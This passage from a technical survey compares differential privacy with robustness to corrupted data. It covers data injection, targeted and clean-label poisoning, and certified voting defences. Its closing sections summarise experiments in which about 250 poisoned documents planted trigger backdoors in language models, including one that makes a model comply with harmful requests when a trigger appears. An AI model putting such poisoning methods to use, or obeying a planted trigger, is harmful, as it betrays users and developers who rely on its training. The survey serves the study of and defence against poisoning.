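ERM learns thresholds on an infinite line robustly, but the construction cannot make it private. The accuracy guarantee for real-valued estimates assumes that two nearby outputs are about equally good. For thresholds, whether that holds depends on the unknown distribution D, because two thresholds 0.001 apart disagree on half of all inputs if D puts half its probability between them.

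Suppose all temperatures lie in an interval of width 10^(−60) around the true threshold 0.5, half of them below it and half above. Every threshold outside this interval has error 1/2. With 1,000 examples, changing about 500 is enough to make ERM return any given threshold outside the interval, so for ε = 0.5 each of these thresholds has weight at least about e^(−125), or 5 × 10^(−55). Thresholds inside the interval have weights of up to 1, but they make up only 10^(−60) of the range from 0 to 1. The mechanism therefore returns a threshold inside the interval about twice in a million runs.

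A larger sample would solve the problem for this distribution, but for every sample size there is a narrower distribution that causes the same failure. Choosing a different ρ does not help, because no single distance suits all distributions. The approximate-privacy version also requires a distance fixed in advance. No other conversion could succeed either, because Alon and colleagues proved that no private learner for these thresholds exists.

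### Hypothesis tests and Bayesian estimates

In hypothesis testing, where the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced a sample, the two conversions match privacy and robustness up to constant factors. But the sample sizes for private and robust tests grow very differently. Reducing ε by some factor increases the sample size for a private test by at most about the same factor. For a robust test, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that even a slight increase in the corruption rate η can make the sample size many times larger.

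An example from earlier work on private testing has three outcomes. Their probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 under the first distribution, and 0.002, 0.509 and 0.489 under the second. (These values come from setting the example's free parameter to 0.01.) On clean data, about 1,000 draws are enough, because seeing the first outcome proves that the second distribution is the true one. If an adversary can corrupt more than about 0.2% of the draws, it can remove or imitate this outcome. The test must then rely on the small differences between the two distributions on the other two outcomes, which takes about 10,000 draws. Both sample sizes ignore constant factors.

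The private sample size n is about 1,000/ε for ε between 0.1 and 1. It reaches 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and stays there until ε falls to 0.01. The conversions match a private test with a robust one that tolerates a corruption rate of about 1/(εn). For n below 10,000, the smallest possible ε is 1,000/n, so the tolerated rate stays at 0.001. At n = 10,000, ε can fall from 0.1 to 0.01 without more draws, so the tolerated rate jumps from 0.001 to 0.01 even though the private sample size has no jump as ε changes.

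Subsampling can strengthen a test's privacy by a constant factor if the sample grows by a constant factor. The jumps rule out a similar general method for robustness, even one that raises the tolerated corruption rate by only 1%.

Private Bayesian estimation can require a robust estimate of a quantity that is normally very sensitive to corruption. Suppose the unknown mean of a Gaussian distribution comes from a known Gaussian prior. Without privacy, the best estimate is the sample average pulled towards the prior's mean. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore had to approximate the sample average privately, which it did by converting a robust algorithm into a private one. The robust algorithm has to estimate the clean sample's average from corrupted data, even though a single extreme record can move an ordinary average arbitrarily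 far.

With unlimited computing time, privacy adds an error of order d/(εn) in d dimensions. The polynomial-time algorithm of Chen and colleagues adds a further error of order d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)). For d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sample average already differs from the true mean by about 0.1, so privacy adds relatively little to the total error. Chen and colleagues also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid the larger privacy error if its failure probability must be exponentially small in d. They prove a lower bound for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, and researchers often use such bounds as a guide to what polynomial-time algorithms can do.

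Robustness usually means staying close to the true parameter, but the accuracy of the inverse-sensitivity mechanism depends on how far the estimate itself moves when records change. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, study this movement directly. For one-dimensional Gaussian data, changing one record typically moves the median by order 1/n, while its usual robustness guarantee allows a change of order 1/√n. In d dimensions, they prove that any estimator of a Gaussian mean with the optimal order of accuracy can move by at least order

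η + √(ηd/n)

when an adversary changes a fraction η of the records. The inefficient algorithm of Chen and colleagues leads to an estimator that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Privacy as a defence against injected data

Group privacy also covers data injection. If an attacker adds k records to n − k clean ones, the resulting dataset differs from a clean sample of size n in k records. In 2019, Ma, Zhu and Hsu expressed this protection in terms of the attacker's goal. Suppose the attacker wants to lower a nonnegative objective, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker has chosen. Injecting k records can reduce the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the same limit applies to the objective's expected value. With ε = 0.1, the attacker must inject at least 24 records to cut that expected value to a tenth.

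Ma, Zhu and Hsu also designed attacks on two standard private learning methods, one that adds noise to the trained parameters and one that adds noise to the function the learner minimizes. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough records, which is consistent with the theorem. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they did not involve large neural networks.

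For a neural network trained with a large ε, the theorem offers almost no protection. At ε = 8, one injected record can multiply the bound on the failure probability by nearly 3,000, and two can multiply it by almost nine million. The usual private training method limits how much each example can affect an update and adds noise to the updates. This may weaken real attacks more than the theorem guarantees, but only experiments can show by how much.

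A larger ε is sometimes the better defense against injected data. With ε = 0.5, the exponential mechanism needed about 60,000 examples to learn hundred-feature conjunctions despite 600 false examples. With ε = 0.002, each false example has far less influence, but the stronger noise raises the requirement in the same analysis to about three million. The larger ε works better because the learner's failure probability on clean data shrinks much faster as the sample grows.

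### False reports under local privacy

In the local model, stronger privacy can make an attack easier. An attacker who controls some of the participants can skip the randomization and send any messages it likes. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) calls this a manipulation attack.

In Warner's survey with ε = 0.5, the analyst corrects for the 38% of answers that are false by subtracting 0.38 from the fraction of yes replies and dividing by 0.24. If 1% of the participants, whose true answer is no, always reply yes, they raise the estimate by about 2.5 percentage points. If they instead lied about their answer but randomized it as instructed, they would raise it by one point. With ε = 0.1, the analyst divides by 0.05, and the same 1% can raise the estimate by 10.5 points by always replying yes.

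Cheu and colleagues proved that in every noninteractive local protocol for estimating such a proportion, an attacker who controls a fraction η of the participants can force an error of order η/ε in addition to the usual sampling error. Local privacy makes each message almost independent of the sender's data, so the analyst has to magnify small differences between messages, which also magnifies the effect of the attacker's messages.

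Protocols that estimate how often each of many values occurs are even more vulnerable. With d possible values, the attacker can distort the estimated distribution by about η√d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an attacker who controls about 0.5% of the participants can make the estimate useless for a dictionary of 10,000 words and ε = 0.5.

For statistical queries, the damage does not grow with the number of queries in this way. Cheu and colleagues give a protocol in which manipulation adds error of order η/ε to the answers, if the attackers choose their messages without seeing the protocol's public random bits. An SQ learner with tolerance τ can therefore withstand a fraction of dishonest participants of order ετ. For the threshold learner, the limit was 2.5% on raw data. With Warner's method, it falls to about 1% for ε = 0.5 and 0.24% for ε = 0.1, assuming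 that the attackers are spread evenly over the queries. Locally private learners and SQ learners can learn the same classes, up to polynomial factors, but they differ in their protection against false data.

Group privacy does not prevent these attacks, because it limits only the effect of changing a private algorithm's input records. In the local model, that algorithm is the randomizer on each person's device, and the attacker bypasses it. Cheu and colleagues suggest having devices prove that they ran the correct software, or using cryptographic protocols that imitate a trusted administrator. With a real trusted administrator, a smaller ε does not increase a false record's influence on an average.

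## Injected data aimed at chosen predictions

The guarantees so far limit a learner's average error on new inputs. An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as whether a bank approves a particular loan. A learner can have a tiny average error and still get that prediction wrong.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose an attacker injected 250 of the million records in a training set, so η = 0.00025. With empirical risk minimization (ERM), the attack adds only about 0.025 percentage points to the average error. It shifts any average that a statistical query learner requests by at most 0.00025.

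Now suppose that each record has 100 yes-or-no features, and that features 17 and 63 never occur together in clean data. The injected records all have both features and are labeled 0, although the true rule gives them 1. The class may contain a rule that matches the true rule except that it outputs 0 when both features are present. This rule makes no mistakes on the sample, while the true rule makes 250. If ERM returns this rule, the average error is zero because D gives the combination probability 0, but anyone who can add both features to an input can get the label 0.

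Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. It requires spare capacity in the class, meaning that the class contains a rule that fits the clean data and also gives the attacker's label to the trigger. Manoj and Blum analysed backdoors in these terms in 2021. Thresholds have very little spare capacity. Suppose a million temperatures lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 0.5. Labelling 0.9 as 0 requires a threshold above 0.9, which mislabels about 400,000 clean records, too many for the attacker's 250 records to outweigh.

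### When the attacker knows the test input

Without a trigger, the attacker has to cause an error on an ordinary input drawn from D. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) formalized this kind of attack. The attacker sees both the training sample and the test example, then changes up to ηn training examples before the learner labels the test input. The error is now the probability that some permitted change makes the learner get the test input wrong. The adaptive adversaries described earlier also saw the sample, but they had to choose one corruption for all test inputs, whereas this attacker can choose a different one for each.

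For example, a hundred machines might each have their own failure threshold and supply 1% of the records, with uniform temperatures. This class has v = 100. In a sample of a million, each machine has about 10,000 records. If all 250 injected records concern one machine, they can move ERM's threshold for it past 250 clean records, or 2.5% of the temperature range, in either direction. This raises the average error by only 0.025 percentage points, because the other 99 machines are unaffected. But the attacker can choose any machine, so a share 2ηv of all test inputs, here 5%, is open to attack.

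In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that the optimal error under targeted attacks is of order ηv for essentially every class, when some rule in the class fits the clean data. Under untargeted attacks, ERM's error is only of order η.

The proof of the lower bound uses v inputs that the class shatters. One is common, and each of the others has probability η/2. A rare input appears ηn/2 times on average, so with probability at least 1/2 it appears at most ηn times, in which case the attacker can relabel every copy. The labels of the other inputs give no information about its label, so the learner can only guess. Since the rare inputs have a total probability of η(v − 1)/2, the error is of order ηv. The proof shows that it is at least the smaller of ηv/32 and 1/100. The bound also holds for randomized learners.

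### Voting over disjoint parts

To match the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues divide the sample into about 7ηn parts, train a hypothesis on each, and label every new input by a vote of the hypotheses. If the sample has a million examples and the attacker can make 250 changes, there are 1,750 parts of about 571 examples each. The attacker can affect at most 250 parts, or one in seven.

Each part has about 1/(7η) examples, from which an optimal learner achieves an expected error of at most 7ηv on clean data. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the hypotheses mislabel a random test input is at most six times that, or 42ηv. Otherwise, the attacker can corrupt at most another sixth of the hypotheses (slightly more than a seventh because of rounding), so fewer than a third are wrong and the majority vote is correct.

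For a single threshold, 42ηv is about 1%. For the hundred machines it is 105%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Yet the attacker could reach only 5% of inputs when the learner used plain ERM. The proved upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of over 1,300, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open how far this gap can shrink.

Voting also gives each prediction a certificate. If 1,500 of the 1,750 hypotheses vote for label 1, an attacker must flip 625 votes to force a tie, and each flipped vote requires a changed example in a different part. No attack on fewer than 625 examples could therefore have changed the prediction. The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

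If the parts are consecutive blocks, inserting a record pushes later records into different blocks. Gao and colleagues avoid this by assigning each record to a part based on a hash of its contents, so an injected record affects only one part. They adapted the method from Deep Partition Aggregation, a practical defence by Levine and Feizi that certifies individual predictions but gives no guarantee about how many inputs remain open to attack.

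Gao and colleagues proved that every PAC-learnable class stays learnable if the number b of changed examples grows more slowly than the sample size n. For b = 250 and n = 1,000,000, the simplest version of their learner splits the data into √(bn), or about 15,800, parts of about 63 examples each, and the attacker can change examples in at most 1.6% of the parts. As n grows, the parts get larger and the fraction the attacker can affect gets smaller. If the attacker does not know the learner's random choices, training on a single random subsample of 63 examples is enough, because the subsample contains a changed example with probability at most 1.6%.

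A majority vote usually lies outside the class. For halfspaces with d measurements, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that outputs a halfspace, but its error bound is of order d³η instead of dη.

### Accuracy on rare patterns

Another theorem by Gao and colleagues seems to contradict the rate ηv. An attacker who can flip a fixed fraction of the labels, however small, can push the error of any PAC learner for halfspaces close to 1. Their example has two circles, one directly above the other, with label 1 on the upper circle and 0 on the lower. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane fits all the resulting labels, so an accurate learner predicts the flipped labels, including the target's. The attacker can do this for any point on either circle.

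These halfspaces have a VC dimension of 3, so the bound of 42ηv is far below 1 for small η. The two theorems are consistent because the attack works only on a learner accurate enough to reproduce the flipped arcs, each of which contains a fraction of about η/3 of the data. Each part in the voting learner has only 1/(7η) examples, so most parts contain none from either arc. Most hypotheses are therefore unaffected by the flipped labels, but they would also miss a genuine pattern that rare, so resistance to targeted attacks reduces accuracy on clean data.

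In high dimensions, the attacker needs to change even fewer examples. If inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, changing a fraction of order 1/√d of the examples is enough to defeat learners that output a halfspace. Most points on the sphere lie within about 1/√d of any given plane through the centre, so tilting the plane slightly can change a chosen point's label.

Gao and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and neural networks on real data. The more accurate methods were sometimes more vulnerable to targeted attacks, and two standard ways of discouraging overfitting did not help.

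### Noisy labels and random answers

If no rule fits the clean labels perfectly, deterministic learners can fail badly. Suppose every example has the same input, each label is a fair coin toss, and the learner predicts the majority label among a million training examples. Any fixed answer is wrong half the time, so opt is 0.5. The number of 1s in the training data has a standard deviation of 500, so an attacker who knows the test label and can change 1,000 training labels, or 0.1%, can make the learner predict the wrong label about 98% of the time.

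Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which changing a fraction of the data of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, can force an error of about 2opt or more. No deterministic learner can therefore guarantee an error of opt plus a term that vanishes with η. Their voting method achieves a constant multiple of opt plus a term of order ηv.

Randomness makes the attack much less effective. Suppose the learner picks 1,000 of the million labels at random and predicts their majority. On average, one of the attacker's 1,000 changes is among the chosen labels, and one label decides the majority about 2.5% of the time. The error rises from 50% to about 52.5%, compared with 98% for the deterministic learner.

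Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues generalized this to every class of finite VC dimension in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025). The best possible excess error (the error above opt) is of order √(ηv), up to logarithmic factors. With η = 0.00025 and v = 100, √(ηv) is about 16%, whereas ηv is 2.5%, so targeted attacks can do much more damage when the clean labels are noisy.

The coin example also explains the square root. Let p be the probability of label 1. A learner with low excess error on clean data must nearly always answer 0 when p is well below 1/2 − √η and 1 when p is well above 1/2 + √η, so its probability of answering 1 rises from near 0 to near 1 over a range of width about √η. This range contains about 1/√η steps of width η, so in at least one step the probability rises by order √η. An attacker who can change a fraction η of the labels can make the data look as if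 they came from either end of that step, and chooses the end that makes the wrong answer more likely.

For a class of N rules, the upper bound uses the exponential mechanism from private learning, with weights

e^(−s · r(h)), where s = √(ln N/η)

and r(h) is the error rate of rule h on the sample. Changing a fraction η of the examples changes each exponent by at most √(η ln N), so, as with group privacy, the learner's probabilities barely change. Choosing rules at random instead of always taking the best one adds at most ln N/s to the error rate on the sample, which is also √(η ln N). For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite list of representative rules.

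The bound holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before changing the data. To achieve this, the learner draws one random number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is below the probability with which the original learner would answer 1. In the coin example, an attacker can lower this probability from 0.5 to 0.475. Seeing the random number does not help, because the attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only when the number falls between 0.475 and 0.5. However, the attacker must not be able to choose the distribution D after seeing the random bits.

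Collecting more data does not remove the excess error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(ηv) at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Injecting only correct labels

In a clean-label attack, every injected example has its correct label, since false labels might reveal the attack. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) considers attackers who know the true rule, the training sample and the test input, and who can add any number of correctly labeled examples. The average error of ERM stays low because its hypothesis must still fit the original sample, but individual predictions can be vulnerable.

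Suppose the class consists of intervals, and the true rule labels every number between 0 and 1 as 0. A learner that returns the longest interval containing no example labelled 0 performs ERM. To make it mislabel a target input, the attacker adds correctly labelled points to all the other gaps between examples until the target's gap is the longest. The learner then labels the target 1. The attacker can do this for any input outside the original sample, although each attack causes errors in only one gap.

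A learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the examples labelled 1 is immune to this attack. Additional correct examples can only extend its interval within the true one, so they never cause a new mistake. The learner that finds monotone conjunctions by deleting features is immune for the same reason. So for the hundred-feature conjunctions, the usual 1,479 examples keep the share of attackable inputs below 5% with probability 99%, however many correct examples the attacker adds.

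Halfspaces with two or more measurements have no such learner. In a three-dimensional example, the true plane cuts a sphere in a circle. All the clean inputs lie on this circle and have label 1. The attacker adds points with label 0 from a second circle of the same size that touches the first at the test input. The learner cannot tell which circle marks the true boundary. The test input has label 1 if it is the first circle and label 0 if it is the second, so the learner gets it wrong with probability 1/2.

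A margin makes halfspaces learnable again, but the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with d. Blum and colleagues show that a support vector machine, which picks the halfspace with the widest margin, may need at least e^(d/128)/(768α) examples to resist even one injected point. For α = 0.05, this bound is about 64 examples at d = 1,000 and 2 × 10^15 at d = 5,000.

If the attacker can inject at most k correctly labeled examples, a vote over 10k + 1 parts needs on the order of vk/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. For some classes, every learner needs that many. Since k/n is roughly η, the error is again of order ηv, so requiring correct labels does not always reduce the damage.

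### Withholding a prediction

A learner can also decline to answer when false records could make its answer wrong. If at most 250 records are false and the true rule is in the class, the true rule makes at most 250 mistakes on the sample. The learner can therefore answer only where all rules in the class with at most 250 mistakes agree. Its answers are then certain to be correct, which is a stronger guarantee than a certificate of stability provides.

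In the example with a hundred machines, this learner withholds its prediction on at most about 5% of inputs, all near a threshold. In the backdoor example, it withholds its prediction when features 17 and 63 occur together, because the true rule and the rule with the exception both make at most 250 mistakes. It would do the same without an attack, so spare capacity makes the learner withhold predictions on many unfamiliar inputs.

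According to Chornomaz and colleagues, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma studied certificates of correctness under targeted poisoning in 2022. In 2023 Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty analysed learners that receive examples one at a time, face a clean-label adversary and may abstain when uncertain.

### Backdoors in language models

Large language models learn from web text, to which outsiders can contribute. Earlier experiments on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, however large the training set.

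Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of data. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Training each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds produced 72 models.

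The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable the generated text is. Text was noticeably degraded at a rise of 50, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

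Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern.

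These experiments do not show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining persist through realistic safety training. The experiments also covered only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### Where the theorems stop applying

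The backdoor example with two features suggests why extra clean data did not help. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, adding more of that text cannot contradict what a model learns from the poisoned documents. But the example does not explain how many poisoned documents were needed. With enough spare capacity, ERM could learn a backdoor from a single example, whereas these models needed more than 100. Souly and colleagues suspect from the language-switching experiments that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, which is a property of the training process and not of the hypothesis class.

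The rate ηv does not explain the results either. If v is proportional to the number of parameters, then at 20 tokens per parameter a fixed number of documents gives the same ηv at every model size, which fits the main result. But doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size should halve ηv, and in the experiments this doubling made little difference. Under this assumption ηv would also be in the thousands, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

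Language-model training also violates several assumptions of the theorems. The targeted-poisoning results require the test input to come from D, but someone using a backdoor writes the trigger into the prompt. The theorems treat clean examples as independent draws from one distribution, whereas web pages contain text copied from one another, and developers filter and reweight the data. The theorems concern learners that run ERM, take votes or choose rules at random with known probabilities. Language models learn through many small updates, often in several stages with different data, and they produce text rather than a single label.

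The attacker in these experiments was much weaker than the theorems allow, because its documents did not depend on the rest of the training data. The attack still succeeded, so keeping the data set secret would not have prevented it.

The defences with proofs would be hard to apply at this scale. A vote needs at least 501 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, to withstand 250 poisoned documents, even if all the clean models agree. Dividing 260 billion tokens this way leaves about 520 million for each model, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 26 million parameters. Group privacy would require a very small ε, since even at ε = 0.01 the bound on the failure probability grows about twelvefold when 250 documents change.
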